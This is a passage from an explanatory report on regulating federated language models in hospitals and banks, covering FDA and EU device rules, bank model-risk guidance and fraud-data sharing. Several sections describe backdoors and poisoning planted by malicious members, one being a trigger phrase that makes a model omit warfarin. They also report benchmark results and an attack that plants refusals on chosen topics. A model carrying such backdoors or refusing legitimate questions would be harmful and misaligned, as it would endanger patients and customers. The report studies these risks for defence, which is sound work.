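Reviewers then collect documents that support the ratings, such as a description of the model, a list of who holds each role, the software's privacy settings and the data used to justify any choice of ε. In one worked example, several centres train a simple model on de-identified records for research, and the project needs only an expedited review. In another, they build a language model for clinical decisions from health records and genomic data, and the project needs every check in the top row.

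The encryption in the table is homomorphic, which lets the server combine updates without decrypting them. In NVIDIA's benchmarks, it made training take 20% longer and messages 15 times larger. At that ratio, a 170-megabyte Fed-MedLoRA adapter would grow to about 2.5 gigabytes, which a hospital network can still handle.

For differential privacy, Bottomly and colleagues suggest trying different values of ε on similar public data and choosing the lowest at which the model still works. If that value is unacceptably high, the project's lead should reconsider the model, the need for sensitive data or the federation itself.

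The framework also covers conflicts between hospitals. The hospital developing the model may want to send new training code directly to the others, but their administrators may see unfamiliar code as a threat to their records. If they refuse it, they have to install every change themselves. Staff roles can also raise legal problems, because US rules restrict access to bulk sensitive data by people and organisations linked to certain countries. A model that has memorised its training data could give such a person access to records that never left the hospital.

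The matrix has two weaknesses for language models. Its "and/or" wording lets a high-risk project use encryption without differential privacy, although Bottomly and colleagues acknowledge that encryption does not stop the finished model from memorising patient information. It also omits the memorisation check for low-risk data, which can include de-identified notes. Since de-identification misses some identifying details, a hospital should test any language model trained on clinical notes for memorisation. Bottomly and colleagues present the tools as illustrative guides rather than validated instruments, so a hospital can add this test.

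### Harmful advice outside the privacy rules

Even if the four hospitals comply with every rule described here, their shared model could still recommend ten times the correct dose of a drug to a nurse. The patient might die, but the answer would not violate HIPAA's privacy or security requirements because it discloses nothing about anyone. If the model reveals a patient's HIV diagnosis to a stranger, the hospital may have violated HIPAA even though the answer is accurate.

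The part of the Security Rule most relevant to poisoning requires hospitals to protect electronic PHI from improper alteration. An employee who falsifies clinical notes before training alters PHI, but a member that trains on invented harmful questions and answers does not, because no patient record changes. GDPR similarly requires personal data to be accurate, but a wrong statement about a drug's usual dose is not personal data.

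Privacy rules can make harmful advice harder to trace to its source. If the shared model starts recommending dangerous doses, hospital A may want to read the notes hospital D trained on, but it needs a legal basis to see them.

Bottomly and colleagues include patient safety in their risk ratings, and their check for resistance to attack could uncover some poisoning. But their matrix has no specific check for whether a model still refuses dangerous requests or gives safe answers about doses. A hospital that uses the matrix for a clinical assistant should add both tests and repeat them after the last training round.

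## Medical-device rules for a model that keeps changing

Medical-device law is meant to prevent errors such as a recommendation of ten times the correct dose, which may not break any privacy rule. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a device is safe and effective enough to sell. It regulates software according to its intended use, so the same federated model can be a medical device in one product but not in another.

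### Three uses of one model

US law counts a product as a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions, provided that it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace or continuous glucose readings.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, discharge summaries or clinical guidelines.
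3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, instead of relying mainly on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The table applies that guidance to three uses of a federated model that takes only text as input.

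| Use | Likely status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting facts from notes | Usually not a device | A professional can check the facts against the note |
| Suggesting a diagnosis to a doctor | Probably a device | The doctor may be unable to review the basis |
| Advising a patient about a disease | Device | The user is not a health professional |

A program that only fills in registry fields makes no clinical recommendation. If it also feeds a drug-interaction checker, it may still fall outside device regulation, because the FDA lists interaction alerts among its examples of software that is not a device. To qualify, the software must let the doctor see what an alert is based on, such as the sentence that mentions each drug. But if the program misses a drug, the doctor gets no alert to review, so a dangerous error may occur in software the FDA never examined. If the extracted facts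 trigger a sepsis alarm, the software would count as a device, because the FDA treats software for urgent decisions as one.

A diagnostic tool for doctors can also avoid device status, even if it uses AI. It may offer several possible diagnoses. If only one diagnosis is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. In one of the FDA's examples, software trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The FDA considers the software a device because the doctor does not learn which parts of the record it used, how the cases were distributed across sites and patient groups, or which variables influenced the recommendation. The distribution matters because 100,000 cases could mean 10,000 from each site, or 91,000 from one and 1,000 from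 each of the others. Hospitals in a federation could publish those counts without sharing patient records. Explaining a particular diagnosis is harder, since a language model can write a convincing explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer. A consortium should therefore expect its diagnostic tool to count as a device.

Software that gives the same advice directly to a patient is a device, although the FDA may choose not to enforce the rules for low-risk functions. Commercial chatbots are currently outside the FDA's purview, according to MedTech Dive, but a hospital that offers patients a tool for judging their own symptoms would struggle to claim that the tool has no medical purpose.

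These distinctions apply to functions, but retraining changes the whole adapter. If the consortium retrains it to find more drugs in notes, the model's diagnoses may change too. The consortium should either use separate adapters for the two functions or test the diagnostic function after every update.

### Permission for future changes

A company normally needs FDA authorisation before it sells a moderate- or high-risk device. A later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness usually requires another submission. A model that members retrain every three months could therefore require four submissions a year.

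In December 2022 Congress gave manufacturers an alternative, the *predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without seeking authorisation again. Under the FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the changes, give a method for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The 2024 guidance of the same title, which it replaced, recommended the same three parts.

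Suppose ten hospitals have authorisation for a tool that reads an adult's notes and suggests up to three diagnoses to a doctor. They want to add an eleventh hospital and then retrain the adapter. The table uses invented figures to show what their plan might contain.

| Part of the plan | Contents |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Up to five more American general hospitals may join. The base model, adapter rank, inputs, users and patient population stay the same. |
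| Modification protocol | The new hospital supplies at least 2,000 adult records, and a clinician checks a sample. Members retrain with fixed settings. The manufacturer tests the result on 500 cases from each of four hospitals that took no part in training. Overall accuracy must not fall, and accuracy at any test hospital may fall by at most two percentage points. The model must also pass tests for dangerous answers and memorised text. |
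| Impact assessment | More varied patients may improve the model. Risks include lower accuracy for existing members, weaker refusals and poisoned records. The manufacturer keeps the old version ready to restore. |

After the eleventh hospital joins, the retrained model lists the correct diagnosis in 1,668 of the 2,000 test cases (83.4%), up from 1,640 (82.0%). At one test hospital, however, the number falls from 400 of 500 (80%) to 380 (76%). This four-point drop exceeds the two-point limit, so the hospitals cannot release the update under the plan. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that a change needs a new submission if it misses the plan's acceptance criteria or falls outside the plan.

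Such a failure is realistic, since an honest new member also lowered accuracy on an existing member's notes in the Fed-MedLoRA experiment.

The limit also has to suit the size of the test. If only one of the two versions is right on 50 of a hospital's 500 cases, chance alone will typically shift the difference between their scores by about seven cases (√50), or 1.4 points. With 100 cases per hospital at the same rate of disagreement, the typical shift is 3.2 points, and a two-point limit would block many harmless updates.

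Federations may have trouble finding test hospitals, because the FDA recommends that test data generally come from several sites that did not supply training data. A federation that recruits every willing hospital will have no outside hospitals left for testing, and a test hospital that later joins can no longer provide independent cases.

The FDA's guidance on change control plans does not deal specifically with federated language models, but its general rules suggest the following treatment.

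| Change | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Adding a general hospital that meets the plan's conditions | Can be authorised in advance |
| Retraining on newer notes from existing members | Can be authorised in advance |
| Retraining without a member that has left | Can be authorised in advance |
| Adding a children's hospital so that the tool can assess children | New submission |
| Offering the tool to patients | New submission |
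| Adding X-rays as an input | New submission |
| Replacing the base model | Probably a new submission, because the effects are hard to specify in advance |

The FDA encourages manufacturers to discuss a proposed plan with its reviewers before submitting it, which seems especially sensible here.

The plan matters for every version that doctors use. If they use only the model from the last round, the earlier models are only training steps, but a hospital that uses each round's model would have to test each one. Local fine-tuning causes a similar problem because the plan would have to cover ten different versions of the device.

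A change control plan can also help a saboteur, because FDA reviewers approve the conditions for joining without knowing which hospitals will join. If the protocol tests only diagnostic accuracy, a malicious new member could plant a backdoor that the tests miss and that reaches all the other hospitals without another review. The consortium should include its safety tests and its checks on members' updates in the protocol, so that failing them blocks the release.

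### Ten hospitals and one manufacturer

Someone has to submit the plan, investigate complaints and answer to the FDA. The FDA takes its definition of a manufacturer from several existing regulations and its policy on medical software. Broadly, these cover anyone who designs a device, sets its specifications or makes it. Ten hospitals that train a model together could all count as manufacturers.

The practical solution is to choose one legal entity as the manufacturer, such as a company, a lead hospital or a body that the members own jointly. The members would supply updates under contracts that set standards for their data, software and staff. The aggregator is an obvious candidate because it controls the final file, but it would be checking its own work, so the members should also have someone else test the model.

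In October 2026, groups representing doctors and hospitals urged the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety of generative AI devices. They argued that the companies are best placed to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This argument is weaker in a federation, because hospitals help make the product and the company that runs the aggregator may know less about the training data than any of its customers.

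Training data should typically represent the intended patients in characteristics such as age, sex, ethnicity and severity of disease, according to the FDA. A manufacturer that cannot open the records can still document them indirectly:

- Each hospital runs the same counting program and returns totals by year, department and patient group. It withholds very small totals, which might identify someone.
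- It keeps an exact copy of its training set and gives the manufacturer the file's checksum, so that an inspector can later confirm that nobody has changed it.
- It records who labelled the examples and how often two people labelling the same record agreed.
- It lets an independent auditor read a random sample on site, under terms that satisfy HIPAA.

Auditors can use these records to detect careless mistakes more reliably than deliberate deception. Suppose someone has planted text in 250 of a hospital's 50,000 notes, about as many documents as Souly and colleagues used for their backdoor. A random sample of 300 notes would include at least one planted note about 78% of the time (1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ = 0.78), but the auditor would still have to recognise it. A dishonest hospital could also show the auditor one dataset and train on another, unless attested software confirms that the audited dataset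 is the one used for training.

### No generative AI device authorised yet

A US health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that by September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. Some of those devices may use a language model only to sort or label text. But a consortium that wants to sell a diagnostic assistant that writes its own answers has no authorised example to follow.

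The FDA gives some promising devices a *breakthrough designation*, which brings faster and closer attention from the agency but does not authorise their sale. Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners hold it for tools that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports. In late November, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced the same designation for software that drafts radiology reports. The FDA also runs a pilot called TEMPO, in which companies can collect real-world data while exempt from authorisation before sale. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone with an AI voice.

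The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, held its first meeting in November 2024 to discuss generative AI. In an executive summary, the FDA notes that such products can give different answers to the same input, may rely on models that change often, and may query models that are not devices themselves. The committee considered how to evaluate devices before sale, weigh their benefits and risks, and monitor them after sale, according to Medtech Insight's *Generative AI Devices The Focus Of First FDA Digital Health Advisory Committee*.

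In November 2025 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee turned to mental health. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance from the Digital Health Advisory Committee* reports that experts wanted to distinguish products sold directly to consumers from prescription devices with clinical oversight. For a hospital consortium, the same distinction separates a chatbot for patients from a tool for doctors.

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that is neither draft nor final guidance. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that the paper received hundreds of comments and that the agency plans to develop a policy. That could take years. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) compares the new paper with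 the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices in general, which led to an action plan in 2021 and to key guidance only years later. In the meantime the FDA authorised individual devices, including some with change control plans as early as 2020, and other companies learned from those decisions. A federation could therefore apply for authorisation before the policy exists, though it would have little to guide it.

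The discussion paper proposes judging risk on two scales: how far a function directs or takes action, and how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong answer would be. Extracting facts would usually rank low on the first scale, and suggesting a diagnosis would rank higher. But extraction could still rank high on the second scale if an error could cause a clinician to miss a blood thinner. Covington notes that the paper does not specify how much evidence each level of risk would require.

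The FDA also suggests assessing generative AI in roughly the way medical schools assess doctors. A manufacturer would test the model on benchmarks, confirm the results in clinical settings and keep monitoring it after sale. Independent organisations might run the benchmarks and hold the test data, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). This would suit a federation because no member could train on the test data.

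The FDA asks whether it could accept greater uncertainty before a device is sold in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Monitoring can reveal a gradual loss of accuracy, but it is much less likely to reveal a backdoor whose trigger has not yet appeared, so it is a poor substitute for testing for poisoning before release.

The supplier of the base model could also voluntarily give the FDA a confidential file about the model, which device manufacturers could then refer to in their own submissions. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each manufacturer would still have to show that its own device was safe and effective, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). A consortium that uses a downloadable model has an advantage because it can keep the version it tested, whereas the supplier of a model used through an online service may change it.

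### Two sets of rules in Europe

European law exempts less software than US law does. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, has no exemption for software whose advice a doctor can review independently. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, the second-lowest of four risk classes. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or an operation, and class III if it could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health. An independent organisation called a *notified body* must assess devices in class IIa or higher before they are sold.

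A tool that suggests diagnoses would therefore need review by a notified body, even if it met all four American conditions. A program that only stores or searches notes would usually not be a device, but one that checks a patient's drugs for dangerous combinations probably would be.

European hospitals can make devices for their own use under lighter rules, but only if they do not transfer the devices to another legal entity. The members of a federation are usually separate legal entities and all receive the shared model, so they probably could not rely on this exemption.

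The EU's AI Act adds further duties for high-risk AI systems, which include medical devices that need a notified body's assessment. The manufacturer must manage risks throughout the product's life, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. Training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The Act also calls for appropriate measures against data poisoning and model poisoning. A manufacturer that has never seen its members' records would find the duties on training data especially hard to meet.

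The AI Act has a counterpart to the American change control plan. Changes to a learning system do not count as a "substantial modification" if the maker defined and documented them at the first assessment. The device regulation still applies, so the consortium would have to agree with its notified body on which updates need a new review.

Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the high-risk duties for medical devices were to start on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to 2 August 2028 at the latest, and in December it proposed removing medical devices from the Act's direct high-risk requirements. On either timetable, these duties did not yet apply to medical devices in December 2026. The device regulation already applies, so a European hospital cannot put off its medical-device assessment until the AI Act's dates are settled.

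### How much error is acceptable

None of these rules sets an error rate below which a model is safe enough. Digital Health Insights notes that the FDA's discussion paper leaves open what "good enough" means for generative AI. Manufacturers in the US and Europe commonly use ISO 14971, an international standard for managing medical-device risks, which also sets no universal limit.

ISO 14971 defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The manufacturer decides in advance which risks it will accept, identifies what could go wrong, and estimates how often each failure would injure someone and how badly. It then reduces the risks, weighs the remaining risks against the expected benefits, and updates the analysis once the device is in use.

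Consider a tool that builds medication lists for 100,000 patients a year, again with invented figures. If 5% take warfarin, that is 5,000 people. The model leaves warfarin off the list for 1% of them, or 50. One in ten of those 50 then receives a prescription that interacts with it, and pharmacists catch four of those five errors. If a fifth of the patients whose errors go uncaught bleed seriously, the tool causes

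5,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.2 serious bleeds a year

or one every five years. The standard does not dictate whether that is acceptable. The answer depends on the benefit and on the alternatives, including how often staff omit warfarin when they compile the list by hand. European law also requires the maker to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, so reaching a numerical target may not be enough.

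Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer has to try a safer design first, then protective measures, and only then warnings to users. For this tool, a safer design would compare the extracted drug list with pharmacy records, and a protective measure would require a pharmacist's review whenever the two disagree. Warning doctors that the software may miss drugs is the weakest of the three, since doctors use the list to avoid reading every note.

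The calculation assumes that errors occur by chance at a rate the manufacturer can measure, but poisoning breaks that assumption. A backdoor might make the model omit warfarin every time a certain phrase appears in a note, and a test on ordinary notes would still show a 1% error rate. Nobody can estimate from past cases how likely an insider is to plant one. When a manufacturer cannot estimate a probability, ISO 14971 requires it to list the possible consequences and use them to evaluate and control the risk. A consortium would therefore have to account for a backdoor that might kill patients, even if it had never seen one.

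## Bank rules on models, suppliers and customer treatment

For most models, American bank supervisors have no equivalent of FDA authorisation. A bank decides when a model is ready, and examiners may later ask how it reached that decision. Suppose a bank with $50 billion in assets trains a model with four competitors, and each of the five holds a fifth of the training data. The bank wants one version to answer customers' questions, another to flag fraudulent payments and a third to assess loan applications.

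### The guidance that replaced SR 11-7

*Model risk management* is how a bank checks whether a model is wrong, or whether staff are using it for something it cannot do. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the standard American text, SR 11-7, in April 2011. On 17 April 2026, they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

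The main practices are still the same:

- Developers state what the model is for, justify their data and method, and test it, for instance on loans made after the training data ends.
- Validators check the model, normally before its first use. They need enough expertise to challenge the developers, enough independence to be objective and enough authority to get changes made.
- Staff monitor the model in use and adjust or rebuild it if it stops performing as expected.
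- The bank keeps an inventory of its models. For a federated model, a useful entry would give the base model, the training round, the members that took part and each permitted use.

The agencies have relaxed their expectations for these practices. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, while SR 26-2 lets banks decide the timing. SR 26-2 is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, including the one in this example. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor model management breaks a law or makes the bank unsafe. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models.

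The agencies excluded generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions through other software) from SR 26-2 as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a fraud detector like the one in Swift's trial, but not an assistant that writes answers to customers. The credit version is harder to classify if it is a language model that returns only a probability of default, because SR 26-2 covers that kind of quantitative estimate but the underlying model is generative. The agencies do not address this case. The bank would be wise to treat the model as covered, since a wrong refusal does the same harm whatever software produced it.

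### What examiners can ask about a generative assistant

Despite the exclusion, generative tools such as the assistant remain subject to the risk management and governance expectations that apply to banks in general, as Sullivan & Cromwell point out. By June, regulators had begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. In April, the agencies were planning a public request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

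In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework that applies mainly to generative and agentic AI. The framework calls AI "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for it. Under the framework, a system's risk depends more on what could go wrong and how much the system can do without a person than on how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple program that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal text. By this reasoning, the bank's assistant would need stronger controls once it could move a customer's money.

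Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists several things examiners may consider that matter for a federation: where data came from, how representative they are, and whether monitoring covers both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. A backdoor is one such event, but the framework creates no enforceable standards, so an examiner cannot cite a bank for violating it if the bank never tested for backdoors.

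*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and that their umbrella group published its own examination questions and risk tiers for AI in September.

### Validating a model trained on competitors' records

Validators normally examine how developers chose their data and check its quality. In this federation they can do that for only one fifth of the records. The Federal Reserve recognises that outside suppliers may withhold code, data or methods, but still expects banks to apply the same principles. Its description of third-party products includes "data, parameter values, or complete models", which fits a federation well because a competitor's update is a list of parameter values.

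Validators can learn a good deal by comparing the model's predictions with what happened to the bank's own customers. Suppose 2% of its borrowers default and the average at the other four banks is 4.5%. The average across all five is then

(2 + 4 × 4.5) / 5 = 4%

If nothing in the loan applications explains the difference, a model trained on everyone's loans will predict about 400 defaults among 10,000 of this bank's borrowers, when only 200 occur. The bank would refuse people who would have repaid. Its validators would notice the error and could correct the predictions, but they could not identify the cause from their own records. The competitors may lend to riskier customers, or count a loan as defaulted after 60 days without payment while this bank waits 90. In the second case, the model has learned from inconsistent labels, and correcting the average will not fix every individual prediction.

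This comparison works better for detecting fraud than for lending or answering customers' questions. Many frauds come to light within weeks, but a loan can take years to go bad, and the bank never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. An answer to a customer's question usually has no recorded outcome. The comparison also would not reveal a backdoor unless the bank's past payments contained the trigger, such as a certain payment reference.

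The bank could also train a second model only on its own records and run both models on the same 10,000 applications. If they disagree on 400, a loan officer can read those 400 and see where the competitors' data changed the decision. The Federal Reserve lists such benchmarking among the options when a model's theory is hard to assess. The comparison requires an extra training run and would miss errors both models share, including any that came from the base model.

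Alternatively, the five banks could hire one validator to inspect samples at each bank under a confidentiality agreement. That would give a better view of the training data, but a mistake by the validator would affect all five. Under SR 26-2, each bank should consider the risks that arise when several of its own models rely on the same data, but the guidance does not cover the more serious concern here, which is five banks relying on the same model.

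### Answers that would break other rules

Most of a bank's duties to its customers are binding, unlike SR 26-2, and they apply whether an employee or a model gives the answer. The table gives an example of a harmful output for each duty.

| Duty | What the bank must do | Output that would breach it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer information | Protect it and limit disclosure to other companies | The assistant gives a stranger a customer's name and account number |
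| Supplier supervision | Remain responsible for work done by others | After hidden retraining by the aggregator, the assistant recommends a lender that paid for it |
| Reasons for refusing credit | Give the specific, true reasons | A letter blames a short credit history when the model relied on the applicant's debts |
| Fair lending | Not discriminate on grounds such as race, sex or age | The assistant tells a 68-year-old not to apply because the bank prefers younger borrowers |
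| Misleading statements | Not deceive customers about anything that matters to them | The assistant quotes a competitor's $10 overdraft fee when this bank charges $35 |
| Investment advice | Recommend what is in the customer's best interest | The assistant tells a retiree who needs the money next year to lock it up for five |

The privacy rules of the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 mainly restrict banks from disclosing customers' financial information to unaffiliated companies. They are narrower than HIPAA, which also limits a hospital's own use of records, so the Act generally allows the bank to train on its customers' messages without asking them. Even if someone could recover customer information from the bank's updates, the bank could send those updates to an aggregator that works for it under a suitable contract. The other four banks do not work for it, so if the shared model contains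 customers' details, the bank would normally have to notify those customers and let them opt out before the other banks receive the model, unless an exception applies. One exception covers fraud prevention, which helps with the fraud model but not the assistant.

Under the 2023 guidance on suppliers, which is also non-binding, banks should investigate a supplier before signing, set terms in a contract, monitor the work and plan for the end of the relationship. The agencies have proposed new guidance and extended the comment period on 13 November, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026). Under either version, the bank should find out whether the aggregator retrains the model after the last round. An assistant that recommends a lender for pay could also break the binding rule against misleading customers.

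Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, normally requires a bank that refuses credit to notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must state the main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. The bank also cannot rely on a language model's own explanation of the refusal, which may be as misleading as its explanation of a diagnosis.

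A better method is to change one fact at a time and run the model again. Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default exceeds 5%, and the model predicts 8% for an applicant. Replacing the applicant's debts with those of a typical approved borrower lowers the prediction to 4.5%, while replacing the length of their credit history lowers it only to 7.6%, so the debts are the main reason for the refusal. The main reason is harder to identify when several facts act together, but the method doesn't require access to competitors' records.

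In a federation, a bank with a clean fair-lending record can end up discriminating because of a competitor's past decisions. If one member used to refuse people from certain neighbourhoods, the shared model may learn from that member's labels to do the same. The law on unintended discrimination is unsettled. In 2015 the Supreme Court accepted claims based on discriminatory effects under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. But in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing such claims from Regulation B. Whether or not that proposal is adopted, treating an applicant worse because of their race or sex is illegal. The bank can test for this by submitting applications that differ only in a name or another clue to the applicant's background.

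The overdraft error is also more likely in a federation, because the assistant has learned from conversations at five banks with different fees. The bank can reduce this risk by having the assistant look up fees in an approved document instead of relying on what it learned in training.

The rules for investment advice depend on which part of the company provides it. If the assistant serves customers of the bank's brokerage arm, its recommendations must meet the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest. Telling a particular customer to buy a bond would count as a recommendation, but explaining what a bond is normally would not.

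### Europe and Hong Kong

The European Union has turned more of these expectations into binding law. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks to manage technology risks, test their systems, report major incidents and keep a register of technology suppliers. The AI Act adds rules for particular uses of AI. Hong Kong relies more on supervisory guidance. In August 2024 the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) issued a circular on customer-facing generative AI.

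| Use | DORA | EU AI Act | HKMA circular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer questions | Technology and supplier duties | Customers must know they are dealing with AI | A person stays in control during early use; customers can opt out where practicable |
| Fraud detection | Technology and supplier duties | Exempt from the high-risk credit category | Applies only if the system is generative and faces customers |
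| Consumer credit scoring | Technology and supplier duties | High-risk | Applies only if the system is generative and faces customers |

DORA is the most useful of the three for dealing with the aggregator. For important services, the bank's contract must give it rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and the bank needs a plan for leaving. But leaving a federation is awkward because the other banks keep copies of a model trained partly on this bank's customer data. DORA also does little to address whether a model's answers are fair or true, so a model could refuse every applicant over 60 while the systems that run it meet every technical requirement.

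The AI Act fills some of that gap because its high-risk duties, described earlier for medical devices, also apply to credit scoring. The duties on training data would be as hard for a bank to meet as for a device manufacturer. The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the start date for credit scoring, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Unless that delay has become law, the duties already apply. EU consumer credit rules that took effect in November 2026 also let people ask for a human review when a lender assesses them automatically.

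Hong Kong's approach is simpler and may suit a federated assistant better, because a person can stop a bad answer without knowing which bank's data caused it. It is also expensive because of the staff time. If the assistant drafts 10,000 answers a day and employees spend one minute checking each, that takes 167 hours, or about 21 full-time shifts. The employees would probably catch the wrong overdraft fee, but might well approve a plausible recommendation caused by a backdoor.

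### Sharing fraud data in real time

On 12 June 2026 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, clarified that banks may tell each other about suspected fraud as it happens. This weakens the case for keeping banks' fraud data separate, though less than it appears to.

The clarification concerns section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which protects financial institutions from liability when they share certain information. Clyde & Co's *FinCEN Issues New Guidance on Section 314(b) Information Sharing* (2026) notes that the Act mentions only terrorist activity and money laundering. FinCEN reasons that money laundering covers handling the proceeds of many crimes, including fraud. A bank can share information under section 314(b) if it suspects fraud, without first tracing the proceeds.

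Under Section 314(b), banks can share almost anything relevant, including names, account data and alerts from their monitoring systems, according to McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b) information sharing includes fraud* (2026). The U.S. Treasury's examples include a new payee followed by a large transfer. Many banks were already sharing such information. Pape (2026) reports in *9/11 inspired counterterrorism. Now we have counter-fraud*, using FinCEN's own count, that most of the information banks share under the programme concerns fraud, and less than half concerns money laundering or terrorist financing.

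Direct sharing lets the victim's bank and the recipient's bank compare their records of a payment, which they cannot do by averaging their models. Banks could also build a shared detector without federated training by sending one another their suspected frauds, which each bank would train on alongside its own honest payments. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud* says a bank can use the information it receives to strengthen its anti-money-laundering programme.

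But the protection covers suspicious activity, and most training data are not suspicious. In the earlier example, 1,000 of ten million payments were fraudulent, so banks could not rely on section 314(b) to pool the other 9,999,000. Under eCFR's *Voluntary information sharing among financial institutions*, a bank may also use the information it receives only to identify and report money laundering or terrorism, to decide whether to open or keep an account or enter a transaction, or to comply with related rules. A bank could therefore turn away a suspected fraudster who applies for a loan, but training an assistant or a general credit model would not fit these purposes.

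Sharing alerts also exposes innocent customers. If a bank passed on all of the roughly 10,800 alerts in that example, about 93% would concern honest payments. The people who made those payments might have trouble opening accounts elsewhere without knowing why, since the bank doesn't have to tell them. Federated training avoids sending out these lists of names, provided the updates do not leak the names.

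Some banks may also hesitate because FinCEN's clarification is guidance and does not change the law. *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* (Pape, 2026) reports that the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, welcomed the guidance but wants Congress to write the protection into statute. Participation is voluntary, as the Federal Reserve's *Guidance Clarifying Fraud-Related Information Sharing Under Section 314(b)* (2026) confirms. Banks that take part must register with FinCEN every year and check that the recipient has registered too. Foreign banks qualify only if US law requires them to run an anti-money-laundering programme, so an international federation like the one in Swift's trial probably could not use section 314(b) for all its members.

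A bank that files a suspicious activity report about a customer with FinCEN may not tell the customer that the report exists. An assistant that told a customer "we held your transfer because we reported it to FinCEN" would break this rule, even if the statement were true. Banks may discuss a report with each other only if they are filing it jointly or considering doing so. The bank should therefore keep these reports out of the assistant's training data and label payments for the fraud model by whether investigators confirmed the fraud, not by whether the bank filed a report.

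## Tests of harmful medical and financial answers

Studies of federated defences mostly measure whether a model refuses openly harmful requests, such as the 520 in AdvBench. Medical and financial researchers have also built tests of whether a model gives harmful answers to reasonable questions.

### What the defence studies count

The classifier in *Safe-FedLLM* has some of the best AdvBench results of any federated defence. The table shows the paper's percentages as numbers of answers. Rule counts answers without a refusal phrase, and MD-Judge counts unsafe answers. "Attack" means that three of the ten members were malicious.

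| Model and training | No recognised refusal | Judged unsafe |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no attack | 48 | 126 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, attack, FedAvg | 251 | 443 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, attack, shadow adapter | 42 | 119 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, attack, shadow adapter | 11 | 16 |

The defence made Llama about as safe as it is after training with honest members only. That is not very safe, since 119 unsafe answers is almost a quarter of the list. The two measures also gave different results, because an answer can begin with "I'm sorry" and then comply. Only 42 answers lacked a refusal phrase, so at least 77 of the 119 unsafe answers contained one.

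Ye and colleagues also used AdvBench, as did Zhu and colleagues for FedDetox, whose harmful training examples included hate speech and violence. AdvBench suits a company worried about users who want help with a crime, but most people who question a hospital's assistant want a correct answer.

Attackers can also plant refusals in a shared model. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), each honest member trained on 500 examples, 3% of which taught safe behaviour, and the shared model scored 95 on MD-Judge. Malicious members then trained on examples that refused questions about a chosen topic, such as lawyers, and the shared model learned to refuse those questions too. In a hospital, a similar attack might make the model refuse to discuss one company's drug. AdvBench would not reveal this, because it counts a refusal as a success.

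### HealthBench and its successors

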